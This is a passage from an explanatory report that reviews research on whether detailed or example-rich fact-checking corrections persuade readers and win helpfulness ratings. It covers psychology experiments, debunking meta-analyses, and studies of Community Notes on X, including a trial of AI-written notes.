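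In another test, closer to the situation of someone reading a note, Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students whether they would order a head CT scan for a patient with a fever and headache. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible, but half were given only sinusitis as an example, which doesn't normally call for a scan, while the rest were given sinusitis and four more serious conditions. The students with the longer list were more likely to order the scan (32%, compared with 20%), although the patient's symptoms were identical.

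But a list can also have no effect, or the opposite one. Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, varied whether the listed instances were typical of their category. Typical instances made no difference on average, and atypical ones lowered the judged probability. Participants thought death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease", though the two mean the same. Sloman and colleagues suggest that people read a list too narrowly, thinking of the listed diseases instead of the common ones that would otherwise have come to mind. A list should therefore raise the judged probability most when it mentions strong possibilities that people would have missed.

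People also tend to judge an event more likely when the examples in its description are diverse. In *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Pillai asked people to judge the probability of events such as an Italian businessman travelling to "Warsaw, Budapest, Prague or some other European city". Other people saw a more diverse list of Warsaw, Marseilles and Helsinki. In one experiment with 131 people and 12 such events, the average probability was about 54% with diverse examples and 49% with similar ones. In a later experiment, with its analysis fixed in advance, 494 people judged an event involving either a car or an illness, and the averages were about 66% with diverse examples and 61% with similar ones. In the pilot study, descriptions without examples scored between the other two, so a list of similar examples may make an event seem no more likely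 than giving no examples.

The reason for the diversity effect isn't clear. Hadjichristidis and colleagues expected diverse examples to remind people of more parts of the category. When they asked people to name further examples, those who had read a diverse list covered slightly more subcategories (2.99 on average, compared with 2.76). But people who covered more subcategories tended to give lower probabilities, which doesn't fit that explanation.

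For the Nobel note, a writer could list either Donna Strickland (2018), Andrea Ghez (2020) and Anne L'Huillier (2023), or Marie Curie (1903), Maria Goeppert Mayer (1963) and Strickland. The lists are equally long and both refute the post. If the diversity effect carries over to notes, raters should find the second list more convincing.

In *Generating Support*, Eva and Brooks (1999) explain people's response to lists as a sensible one. A list suggests that a category is large, because someone who can easily name three instances could probably name more. They compare this to estimating the size of a choir from its volume without picking out individual voices. If a category seems larger, it is reasonable to give it a higher probability. An impression of size doesn't require a list, so a note that only says "many times" might benefit as well. That would fit the "enigma" ranking, in which a note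 with the phrase "multiple times" came second without naming any occasion.

All these experiments used lists of possibilities, any one of which would have been enough for the event to occur. A fact-checking note that lists three prizewinners, however, is true only if all three won. The experiments are therefore relevant to how sure a rater is that the post is false, but not to whether everything in the note is true. They suggest that examples should help most when raters could not have thought of them, and that a few obscure examples could be less convincing than the general statement.

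### The number of arguments as a shortcut

A reader who doesn't want to evaluate each argument can simply notice that there are a lot of them. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo tested this in an experiment published in 1984. They asked 168 undergraduates to read arguments for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam. Some students read three arguments and others nine, and the arguments were either all strong or all weak. The researchers also varied the stakes by proposing a change that would either affect the students themselves or come too late to affect them.

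The number of arguments mattered more to students with little at stake, while the quality of the arguments mattered more to students whom the change would affect. In a smaller pilot study, students with little at stake agreed more with three strong and three weak arguments together than with the three strong ones alone. Adding the weak arguments did not increase agreement among students who expected to take the exam. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985) point out in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* that people who use this kind of shortcut should find long messages more persuasive than short ones and rarely notice differences in quality.

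Petty and Cacioppo explain these results with two routes to persuasion. People who are able and motivated to think about a message follow the central route and weigh its arguments. Others follow the peripheral route and rely on simple cues, such as the number of arguments or who is making them. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, found a similar pattern with magazine advertisements. Argument quality had more influence on students who were highly involved with the product, while endorsements from famous athletes had more influence on the others.

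The theory's claim about argument quality has held up in many later studies. According to *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), researchers often reused the original materials and again found that strong arguments persuaded highly involved people more than weak ones did. This result does not replicate the effect of the number of arguments. Researchers also disagree about whether people follow two routes. Stiff, in *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, a meta-analysis of the effects of supporting information, prefers a model in which attention is limited but can expand with the demands of a task. On that view, a reader could weigh a note's arguments and be swayed by their number at the same time.

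How far this applies to notes depends on how hard raters think. A volunteer who rates dozens of notes in an evening has little reason to check every example, so a long list might win approval by its length. A rater who cares about the topic will probably look at the examples, and may mark a note down for weak ones. Suppose the Nobel note also mentioned that Lise Meitner received many nominations. This is true but doesn't refute the post, since a nomination is not a prize. Adding her should therefore make the note more appealing only to raters who just count the names.

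Long lists can also make people suspicious. In *When Three Charms but Four Alarms* (2014), Shu and Carlson varied the number of positive claims in messages such as advertisements. When the source clearly wanted to persuade, people's impressions were best with three claims and worse with four or more. The fourth claim made people more sceptical of all the claims. When the source had no such motive, impressions did not peak at three.

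Three is probably not the best number of examples for every fact-checking note, because examples that refute a statement differ from claims about why a product is good. But the source's motive probably matters for notes too. A rater who thinks a note's writer is campaigning against a politician may see a long list as an attack, while a rater who trusts the writer may see it as good research. On X, a list that pleases one side and makes the other suspicious would shift the note factor but barely raise the note intercept.

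### Statistics and stories

Communication researchers have often compared statistical evidence, which summarises many cases in figures, with narrative evidence, which describes one case or a few. Stories are often no more persuasive than statistics in these comparisons, although they should be if people simply liked particulars. Allen and Preiss combined the available experiments in *Comparing the Persuasiveness of Narrative and Statistical Evidence Using Meta-Analysis* (1997) and found a small advantage for statistics.

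Later analyses suggest that whether statistics or stories are more persuasive depends on the outcome and the topic. *The Differential Impact of Statistical and Narrative Evidence on Beliefs, Attitude, and Intention* (Zebregs and colleagues, 2015) found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on intentions. *When Poignant Stories Outweigh Cold Hard Facts* (Freling and colleagues, 2020) found that stories were more persuasive than statistics when people were emotionally engaged, for instance by a severe threat or a question about their own health, and less persuasive otherwise.

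A note usually tries to correct a belief, and statistics did better than stories at influencing beliefs. For a post about rising burglary, these results give some reason to expect that the city-wide figure would persuade readers at least as well as an account of one street. They also suggest that examples may be more persuasive in a note about a frightening disease than in one about a politician's vocabulary. But the results only partly apply to lists, because a list of five names and dates has no characters or plot to engage readers' emotions and may seem more like data than a story.

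### Telling the explanations apart

None of the individual experiments described above used a real correction of a false post, and they differ in whether they held accuracy constant. The studies of concrete wording came closest to holding it constant, because the two versions of each statement had the same content and were either both true or both false. However, Henderson and colleagues found that Hansen and Wänke had not fully balanced the true and false statements between the two kinds of wording in the original study, and corrected this in their replication.

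In the experiments on unpacking, both descriptions referred to the same event, so any difference in the probability people gave it came from the description. But they weren't judging true or false notes. Bell and Loftus used court cases in which the volunteers could not check what the witnesses had seen. Petty and Cacioppo varied how strong the arguments for a policy were, not whether they were true, and a true argument can be weak. These experiments can't show whether detail makes people accept false corrections.

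A preference for Note B over Note A would fit every explanation, because a correction that lists examples usually has more detail, more concrete wording, more instances and more apparent arguments. Researchers could separate the explanations with counterfactual pairs, and the table shows how to write these for the Nobel post using only true statements.

| Explanation | Change to the note | Result that would support it |
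|---|---|---|
| Detail suggests a careful writer | Add an irrelevant detail to a note without examples | Raters think the writer better informed and the note more convincing |
| Concrete wording seems truer | Replace "was a joint laureate" with "won a share of the prize" | The rating rises although the note contains no new facts |
| Examples fill out the category | Replace three recent winners with three from different periods | The rating rises, although the number of examples is the same |
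| Raters count arguments | Add Meitner's nominations to a list of winners | The rating rises among raters with little at stake, but not among careful ones |
| More examples are better evidence | Add another genuine winner from a separate source | The rating rises even among careful raters who check the sources |

As in the "enigma" case, raters may be answering a broader question than the one the post raises. Here the broader question is how often women have won the prize, and winners from different periods are better evidence on that. Researchers would therefore need to ask raters separately how sure they are that the post is false and how often they think women have won. If only the second answer changes, the more varied list has affected what raters believe about the prize's history without making the correction more convincing.

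## Whether detailed corrections change beliefs more

Raters can like a note that doesn't change anyone's mind. To test whether detail changes beliefs, researchers show people a false claim, correct it briefly or at length, and measure what they believe afterwards, sometimes weeks later. In most of the results, an explanation works better than a bare "this is false", but there is little reason to think that a livelier correction works better than a plain one. Many of the experiments also vary length, explanation and the number of arguments at the same time.

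### The overkill backfire effect

For years, a popular guide advised fact-checkers to use few arguments. In *The Debunking Handbook Part 3* (2011), Cook and Lewandowsky warned of an "overkill backfire effect", writing that corrections with three arguments weakened a myth, while those with twelve reinforced it. They reasoned that people more readily accept information that is easy to process, so a simple myth can be more attractive than a complicated correction.

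The evidence for this claim, which would mean that raters who favour long lists might be choosing notes that do harm, was weak. The Handbook based its comparison of three arguments with twelve on a 2007 review by the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, which discusses experiments in which people had to think up arguments themselves. Thinking up twelve is hard, and people may take the difficulty as a sign that the case is poor, but reading twelve that somebody else has written is much easier. PLOS Blogs' *Debunking Advice Debunked* (2017) argued that the evidence had never been strong enough to support the Handbook's recommendations.

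Older research on persuasion also suggested the opposite. The Rotman School of Management describes a mock trial in which the prosecution and the defence each presented one, four or seven arguments. People thought the defendant guiltier when the prosecution gave more arguments, and less guilty when the defence did.

The psychologist Ullrich Ecker and colleagues, including Lewandowsky, tested this directly in three experiments, reported in *Refutations of equivocal claims* (2019). People read counterarguments to disputable claims. Four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did, and sometimes more. Irrelevant counterarguments did not reduce belief, although people found them moderately persuasive. The number of arguments therefore can't fully explain the effect, and how persuasive people found an argument was a poor guide to whether it reduced their belief.

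Skeptical Science's *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, which Cook and Lewandowsky wrote with Ecker and 19 others, calls this study the only direct test of the overkill effect. It changes the earlier edition's advice, concluding that a larger number of relevant counterarguments generally reduces misconceptions more.

That conclusion depends heavily on one set of experiments, and two of the researchers who ran them also wrote the Handbook. The experiments varied the number of arguments, but extra arguments also add length and information. The experiments also didn't test as many as twelve arguments, though this matters little for notes on X, which rarely have room for more than six. A bigger difference from the experiments is that many notes deal with plainly false claims, which one good counterexample can refute.

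### Explanations and bare denials

Most experiments on detail compare a denial with an explanation. An explanation can help by replacing the false account of an event with a true one. The Institute for Public Relations' *How Effective is Providing Alternative Explanations When Challenging Misinformation* summarises an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler about a fictional politician who left office amid rumours of bribery. Denying the rumours only partly reduced people's false beliefs. When people also learned that the politician had left to take another job, the effect of the rumours disappeared.

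A correction that lists examples usually adds evidence rather than explaining an event. The post about women and the Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't describe an event that needs another cause, so adding Donna Strickland's name only provides more evidence. Nyhan and Reifler's result is a reason to prefer a note that tells readers what really happened, which may not be the note with the most examples.

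Even a short explanation can help. In *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks* (2020), Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues compared tags that only marked a claim as false with refutations of up to 140 characters, half the length of a note on X. The tags reduced belief, but the refutations worked better, according to *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*.

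An explanation may also help later, once people have started to forget the correction. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (2017), corrected myths with varying amounts of explanation and followed people for up to three weeks. Belief in the myths stayed lower when the explanation was more detailed. People over 65 were worse at retaining the correction.

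In another experiment, researchers found no significant effect from merely labelling vaccine myths false. *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation* suggests that people need facts to replace the false claims.

Adding an explanation to a correction doesn't always make it more effective. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, a review, describes a study by Lithander and colleagues on correcting common false beliefs about the brain. One group read each myth followed by "This statement is false." A second group also read an explanation of one to three sentences, averaging 56 words, and a third saw a picture as well. A fourth group received no correction. The bare denial reduced belief as much as the two fuller versions did, both a week and a month later as well as at first. The researchers had expected the explanation to help, and the reviewers call the result "highly puzzling".

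One possible reason is that people in a study trust the experimenter's corrections without an explanation. A reader on X has less reason to trust an anonymous note that says only "This is false", so an explanation may matter more there. Lithander's study didn't test this, because every correction came from the same source.

In all of these comparisons, the corrections with more explanation were also longer, so the results can't show whether people benefited from the reasons themselves or just from spending more time on the correction. Longer interventions are even harder to interpret. One correction of myths about autism treatments ran to about ten pages and was effective, but it also included warnings, graphics and advice on a common reasoning error, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of length.

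### Detail in the meta-analyses

A meta-analysis can look for a pattern across many experiments, even if none of them varied detail by itself. Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Debunking*, combined results from 52 samples with 6,878 people in total. They distinguished three effects, all measured in standard deviations:

- the *misinformation effect*, which is how much more people believe a false claim after seeing it without a correction than if they had never seen it;
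- the *debunking effect*, which is how much a correction lowers that belief;
- the *persistence effect*, which is how much more people still believe the claim after a correction than if they had never seen it.

The average debunking effect was large (1.14 to 1.33, depending on the method of analysis), but so was the persistence of misinformation after correction (0.75 to 1.06). Corrections worked less well when people had thought of reasons why the misinformation might be true.

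Chan and colleagues found that more detailed corrections had larger debunking effects, the result that advice to fact-checkers usually cites. To their surprise, more detailed corrections were also associated with greater persistence of the misinformation.

An invented example helps to make sense of this. Suppose people rate a false claim from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of 2. The average rating is 2 among people who never saw the claim, 8 among those who saw it uncorrected, and 5 among those who read a short correction. The debunking effect is (8 − 5)/2 = 1.5, and persistence is (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. If a detailed correction brings the average down to 4, the debunking effect rises to 2 and persistence falls to 1. Within one experiment the two always add up to the misinformation effect:

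misinformation effect = debunking effect + persistence effect

A better correction of the same misinformation must therefore reduce persistence. Detailed corrections can be associated with both larger debunking effects and more persistence only if the experiments differ in other ways. For example, researchers may have written detailed corrections for more convincing misinformation. If the misinformation had raised the average to 10 and a detailed correction had lowered it to 5.5, the debunking effect would be 2.25 and persistence 1.75, both higher than with the short correction in the first example.

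The second correlation therefore doesn't prove that detail makes a myth persist. But it does weaken the case for detail, because detailed corrections may have tended to address stronger misinformation. They would then have had more belief to remove, which could account for some or all of their larger debunking effect. Only an experiment that randomly assigns short and detailed corrections of the same claim can separate these possibilities.

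When the study came out, Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said that some correction is generally possible but complete correction is very difficult (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2017). In 2023 she and Chan published a second meta-analysis, on false claims about science. Detailed corrections again did better, but the average effect of all corrections was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. Other researchers objected in a 2025 comment, *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*.

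The low average came partly from combining two kinds of comparison. Some experiments compare corrected people with people who saw the misinformation uncorrected, so a successful correction gives a positive number. Others compare them with people who never saw the misinformation, so any remaining belief in it gives a negative number. Chan and Albarracin (2025) defend their approach in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, but note that only 28% of the experiments measured both. In a separate reply to the research-methods blog Data Colada, they split the results. The correction effect was positive, with an interval of 0.28 to 0.50, while persistence, the remaining belief in the misinformation, was 0.34, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.55. They say the combined average doesn't mean that corrections are unsuccessful.

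Corrections of scientific claims change beliefs, but incompletely. The finding about detail is less certain, since it comes from comparing different experiments and from a measure that mixes the two effects. Even so, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement by the American Psychological Association, holds that debunking is most effective when it gives a detailed reason why the misinformation is wrong. It also reports that corrections work about equally well whether their tone is uncivil, neutral or affirming.

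### Stories and tone

A correction can also seem richer without containing more evidence. Ecker, Butler and Hamby (2020), in *You don't have to tell a story!*, tested this by writing two versions of each correction. For example, to correct the myth that stress causes stomach ulcers, the plain version explained that a bacterium is the main cause and that Barry Marshall and Robin Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. The story version told how Marshall's colleagues ridiculed him and how he drank a broth containing the bacterium, fell ill and cured himself with antibiotics.

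The researchers kept the relevant information the same in both versions and the lengths similar, averaging about 111 words each in the first experiment. Separate groups of people rated the corrections beforehand. They found the story versions more vivid and easier to picture than the plain versions, but about equally easy to understand. They also rated the two versions about equally informative in the first two experiments, and the plain version slightly more informative in the third.

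The first experiment used invented news reports, such as one about a wildfire that investigators first blamed on arson and later on a fallen power line. The second used four common myths. The third used two myths that fit conservative views, and only conservatives took part. In each experiment, about half of the people answered questions straight away and the others two days later. The researchers measured reliance on the false information in all three experiments, and also measured change in belief in the second and third.

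| Experiment | People analysed | Main outcome | Bayes factor for no difference, tested at once | Bayes factor for no difference, after two days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 770 | Reliance on the false information | 12.3 | 17.8 |
| Common myths | 776 | Change in belief | 17.4 | 17.6 |
| Myths that fit conservative views | 733 | Change in belief | 9.4 | 16.3 |

A Bayes factor of 12.3 means that the data are 12.3 times as likely if the two versions work equally well as if they differ. All six figures therefore favour the view that telling a story made no difference. The only significant difference in the planned comparisons was that conservatives who read the plain version relied slightly less on the myths two days later than those who read the story. Ecker and colleagues don't conclude from this that stories are worse, because the plain versions had seemed a little more informative.

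The first experiment also shows how small any effect of the format must be beside the effect of having a correction. A common measure of effect size, partial eta squared, can be calculated from the test statistic F:

partial eta squared = F / (F + error degrees of freedom)

Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of otherwise unexplained variation that a difference accounts for. For the plain correction compared with no correction, it was 238.94/(238.94 + 768), or about 0.24, when tested immediately and about 0.13 after two days. For stories compared with plain corrections, F was below 1 at both times, so partial eta squared was below 0.0013.

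Ecker and colleagues paid people to read everything, but outside an experiment, a good story might attract readers who would have scrolled past a plain note. They also acknowledge that stories might help with more emotional topics. Even so, raters who preferred the vivid version of these corrections would not have picked the one that changed beliefs more.

*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) tested whether a correction's tone and depth of explanation affect how people respond to it. The researchers recruited 2,228 people who said they would share a false news story, then sent them a correction. It was either direct or hedged, and it gave either a simple or a detailed explanation of why the story was false. Neither tone nor depth of explanation made much difference to whether people would reply, or to whether they accepted or resisted the correction. People who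 scored higher on analytic or open-minded thinking accepted corrections more, whatever the style.

Martel and colleagues tested short-term engagement, so their result doesn't contradict the finding by Swire and colleagues that detail helps a correction last. They also compared a detailed explanation with a simple one, while Swire and colleagues used a bare "false" label as the baseline, which contains no explanation. Most of the benefit may come from the first few words of explanation.

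### Trust, ratings and beliefs

Readers trust explanations more than bare labels. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs tested this in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (2024). They showed 1,810 Americans 36 posts, some misleading and some not. The misleading posts carried either a community note explaining what was wrong or a simple warning flag attributed to experts or to other users.

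People on both sides of politics found the notes more trustworthy than the flags. The researchers attribute this mainly to the explanation, since people trusted flags from other users less than notes. People who saw notes were also better at identifying misleading posts, at least while they were looking at them. But a note differs from a flag in length, explanation and number of facts all at once, and the experiment didn't compare notes with different amounts of detail.

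The Institute for Public Relations' *Correcting Political and Consumer Misperceptions* reports that corrections of non-political claims were more effective when they included a graphic, such as a meter showing how accurate the claim was, though a graphic may not help with political claims. A meter adds no evidence, so a correction's effectiveness doesn't depend only on how much evidence it contains.

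A change in belief also doesn't show that a correction is good. *Social corrections act as a double-edged sword* reports three experiments, with 1,944 people in the UK, 2,467 in Italy and 2,210 in Germany. Comments from other users calling a news post false made people believe the post less, whether it was actually false or true. The researchers found no evidence that stronger corrections had a larger effect in either case. Most experiments on detail use only true corrections, so they can't show whether detail would make a false correction more harmful.

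Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023) ran eight experiments in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign, questioning the same people more than once. Fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, and the improvement lasted beyond the first survey but faded. Raters judge a note when they read it, so their ratings can't show how long readers will remember it.

A rater's preference for detail is a weak guide to which correction works better, and its value depends on the kind of detail. If a rater prefers a short explanation to a bare denial, most of the evidence suggests that the explanation will change beliefs at least as much, and perhaps for longer. If a rater prefers five relevant examples to two, the 2019 experiments on counterarguments give some reason to expect the five to work better, although they didn't test lists of instances against a plainly false claim. A preference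 for vivid writing or irrelevant facts predicts no gain. A single helpfulness rating combines all these preferences. None of these experiments compared an enumerated correction with an abstract one while measuring both raters' preferences and readers' later beliefs.

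## Ratings of human and AI notes on X

X publishes its notes and ratings, so researchers can study what people approve of outside an experiment. The studies in this section measured features that often go with examples, such as length, links and precise wording, but none counted the examples themselves. They found little sign that raters simply reward detail. Ratings guide the AI systems that write notes, so whatever raters like becomes more common.

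### Persuasion techniques

In *Truth with a Twist*, Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva (2026) used a classifier to look for 23 rhetorical techniques, such as loaded language, repetition and guilt by association, in 2,016,841 notes. They counted a technique only if the classifier scored it at least 0.8. They coded each rating from 1 (Not Helpful) to 3 (Helpful) and averaged the ratings for each note.

The number of techniques in a note hardly predicted its average rating. Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.039. Squared, this means the number of techniques accounts for roughly 0.15% of the variation in how notes rank on helpfulness. The correlation was statistically significant only because the sample was large.

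Some individual techniques made more difference. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva measured this with Cliff's delta. Imagine drawing at random one note that uses a technique and one that doesn't. Cliff's delta is the chance that the note with the technique has the higher rating, minus the chance that it has the lower one:

δ = P(with > without) − P(with < without)

The value of δ runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that neither kind of note tends to do better. If there are no ties, the chance that the note with the technique does better than the one without it is (1 + δ)/2.

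| Technique | Cliff's delta | Chance of the higher rating, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| Oversimplified consequences | 0.255 | 63% |
| Oversimplified causes | 0.115 | 56% |
| Vagueness | 0.085 | 54% |
| Loaded language | 0.041 | 52% |
| Appeal to authority | −0.005 | 50% |
| Guilt by association | −0.088 | 46% |
| Flag-waving (appeals to patriotism or group loyalty) | −0.142 | 43% |

Notes labeled vague did slightly better than others, which is weak evidence against a simple preference for specificity. It is weak because the label covers obscure or confusing wording, and an abstract correction can be clear. Note A in the Nobel Prize example names no laureates, but few readers would find it confusing.

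The classifier also can't determine whether a note is true, which matters for a label like "oversimplified consequences". Many notes on X warn about cryptocurrency scams, and R Street Institute found that a scam-detection service was among the sites that human writers cited most. The classifier might apply that label to an accurate and popular warning that readers could lose all their money by connecting a digital wallet. The delta of 0.255 would then partly reflect the topic. Razuvayevskaya and Bontcheva did not adjust these comparisons for topic or length. Random labelling errors would make the differences look smaller than they are, while errors concentrated on certain topics could create differences unrelated to rhetoric.

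They also used plain averages instead of X's note intercepts, so a technique that only the larger political camp likes could still appear to help.

### Sources and stated reasons

Notes that link to a source get much higher helpfulness ratings. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 41,128 notes and about 2.8 million ratings from October 2022 to June 2023. After adjustment for the note's length, readability and tone, and for features of the post, the odds of a helpful vote were 2.70 times as high for notes with a link. If half of the raters found a note without a link helpful, the model would predict that 73% would find a comparable note with a link helpful.

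Length mattered far less. An increase of one standard deviation in word count raised the odds by 4.9%, which would take a note from 50% to about 51%. The same increase in the post author's follower count lowered the odds by 23%, so ratings depend partly on the post and not only on how well the note is written.

Notes with several links did slightly better than those with fewer. Notes that linked to professional fact-checkers had 41% higher odds of a helpful vote, and those that linked to social media posts had 39% higher odds. Notes that linked to scientific literature had 12% lower odds. This may be because a rater can compare a post with the original clip in seconds, while a scientific paper takes time and training to read. But notes that cite papers may also deal with harder or more disputed claims, and the study can't separate these explanations.

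Raters do penalise some poor sources. Solovev and Pröllochs estimate that raters are about 7% less likely to find a note helpful if it links to a highly partisan website than if it links to one with little political bias. In *Who Checks the Checkers?*, Kangur, Chakraborty and Sharma (2024) also found that notes with lower-quality sources did worse in X's rating system.

The reasons raters tick are harder to interpret. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (Xing, Nakov and colleagues, 2025) covers 104,966 posts whose notes had received a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful by the end of 2024. Of the 18 reasons in the dataset, the most common in a note's favour were that it was clear, gave important context and addressed the claim. The most common against were that the note was unnecessary, missed key points, or contained opinion or speculation. X gives no official definitions of these reasons, so one rater might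 tick "misses key points" because a note has too few examples, and another because it doesn't explain why the post is wrong.

Xing and colleagues also trained language models to predict verdicts and reasons from the text of the post and note alone. They measured success by the F1 score, which is 1 if a model finds every case of a label and never applies it wrongly. The best models reached about 0.92 for the verdict on English notes, but none reached 0.70 for the reasons. A computer can therefore largely predict whether raters will approve of a note without opening its sources. Predicting the verdict was easier than it sounds, because the dataset left out notes still waiting for one. About two-thirds of the posts had only helpful notes, so a model that always answered "helpful" could score about 0.8.

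### A live trial of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker tested an AI writer on X itself from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2026. X gave it access to posts only after enough users had flagged them as possibly misleading. A Grok model searched the web and X for evidence, then OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. It wrote no note for 29.0% of posts because they seemed unlikely to mislead anyone, and none for another 6.9% for lack of evidence. Unlike GitSearch, the AI writer did not read existing notes. Its instructions were to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, and not to invent facts.

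The system wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on 814 of those posts. Li and Bakker analysed 108,169 ratings of these notes from 42,521 raters. X labels AI-written notes, so raters' feelings about AI may have influenced the ratings.

#### The head start of human writers

X made 18.0% of the human notes public and 13.1% of the generated ones. The human notes weren't necessarily better, because people could write as soon as they saw a post, while the AI writer had to wait for users to flag it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings, and generated notes received 22.

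The scoring algorithm penalizes notes with few ratings, so a note with 22 ratings needs an average remainder of 0.56 to become public, compared with 0.47 for a note with 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X published 27.9% of the generated notes and 27.0% of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

#### The mixed model

Li and Bakker's main analysis avoids the publication threshold by predicting individual ratings on X's scale from 0 to 1:

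rating = b₀ + b₁AI + b₂f + b₃f² + b₄(AI × f) + b₅(AI × f²) + note effect + rater effect + error

AI is 1 for a generated note and 0 for a human one. The rater's factor f comes from X's scoring algorithm and is negative for people who rate like the left and positive for those who rate like the right. The model is "mixed" because it combines coefficients that apply to everyone with separate effects for each note and rater. The separate effects account for some notes being better than others and some raters being more generous. Without them, the model would count a hundred ratings of one popular note as a hundred independent pieces of evidence about AI writing.

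With the estimated coefficients, the predicted advantage of a generated note is

0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The advantage is 0.104, or about a tenth of the scale, for a rater in the political centre (f = 0), and nearly the same, 0.100, for a left-leaning rater with a factor of −0.5. It falls to 0.013 for a right-leaning rater with a factor of +0.5, and beyond about +0.55 the model predicts higher ratings for human notes. A version of the model that sorts raters into three groups gives similar results.

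| Raters | Generated notes, average share of Helpful ratings | Human notes, average share of Helpful ratings | Advantage of generated notes in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 0.012 |

Li and Bakker conclude that generated notes received better ratings across the political spectrum. The percentages support this, but in the model most of the advantage seems to come from raters on the left and in the centre. The percentages give every note equal weight and don't adjust for how generous its raters were, which may explain why the right-leaning group appears to favour generated notes more in the first two columns.

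The advantage also depended on the topic. It was largest for health and medicine (0.170) and not distinguishable from zero for posts about AI-generated content (0.031). When Li and Bakker kept only posts with both human and AI notes, the health estimate fell to 0.117 with a standard error of 0.071, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

#### The same people rating both notes

Raters choose which notes to rate, so the two kinds of note may have attracted different raters. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the note intercepts using only people who had rated every note on a post. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. Generated notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18. After adjusting for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, small but statistically significant.

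On these ratings alone, 2.40% of generated notes and 1.89% of human notes would have become public. The rates are low because only about eight ratings per note remained. The analysis also can't remove the effect of the order in which people read the notes, since someone who has just learned the facts from one note may find the next one unnecessary.

The most direct comparison is between the ratings one person gave to a generated note and a human note on the same post. Across 21,978 such comparisons, raters gave both notes the same rating 71.0% of the time, preferred the generated note 15.8% of the time, and preferred the human note 13.2% of the time. Excluding ties, the generated note won 54.4% of comparisons. If each tie counts as half a win, its win rate is 51.3%.

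This is much closer than GitSearch's 69% win rate against human notes. Both the systems and the tests differ. GitSearch's raters had to rank the notes, which may turn a slight preference into a clear win, whereas people on X can rate both notes helpful.

Whether generated notes win more often than human notes depends on the method. On the platform's actual scores, generated notes won 52.3% of 1,020 pairs, but posts with many human notes contributed many of those pairs. When Li and Bakker gave every post equal weight, the win rate fell to 46.4%, with an interval of 42.8% to 50.1%. Generated notes were still at a disadvantage in these scores because they arrived late, so the lower win rate doesn't prove that they were worse.

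#### Longer notes with better sources

The generated notes averaged 35.8 words, compared with 26.9 for the human notes. The generated notes were also harder to read and had slightly more links (1.51, compared with 1.23). Longer notes did not get better ratings. In a model with several text features, one standard deviation more words changed the predicted rating by −0.006, which is indistinguishable from zero. More links were associated with better ratings for human notes but not for generated ones. This difference would make sense if the first link matters most, because the AI writer had to include at least one link in every note.

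Adding all these features to the model reduced the advantage of generated notes only from 0.104 to 0.088, so length, links, readability and tone explain little of it. The model did not include the number of examples in each note, and length does not capture this because a long note can consist mostly of explanation.

Human and AI notes relied on different sources. Human writers cited X itself in 18.7% of their notes, compared with 4.2% for the AI writer. The AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for human writers. The website Media Bias/Fact Check rates the reliability of publishers' factual reporting. On a scale from 0 to 5, the sources in AI notes averaged 3.48 and those in human notes 3.21. But the website had ratings for only 58% of the links in AI notes and 38% of those in human notes, partly because it doesn't rate individual social media posts.

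The reasons raters ticked show that they noticed the sources. The table gives averages for posts with both human and AI notes. Each reason in favour is given as a share of the Helpful and Somewhat Helpful ratings, and each reason against as a share of the Not Helpful and Somewhat Helpful ratings.

| Reason | Generated notes | Human notes | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
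| For: good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% | Yes |
| For: unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% | Yes |
| For: important context | 66.3% | 65.4% | No |
| Against: misses key points | 38.4% | 39.0% | No |
| Against: incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% | No |
| Against: argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% | Yes |
| Against: note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% | Yes |

Better sourcing and a more neutral tone are more likely than greater coverage of evidence to explain why raters on X preferred generated notes. Raters did not tick "important context" more often for generated notes than for human notes, or "misses key points" less often. In the GitSearch evaluation, by contrast, context was the clearest difference between generated and human notes.

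The similar figures for "incorrect" don't show that the human and AI notes were equally accurate. Li and Bakker did not check the notes claim by claim, and raters can tick reasons without checking the facts. For example, a rater may tick the reason for good sources only because they saw a Reuters link.

### Success rates across the platform

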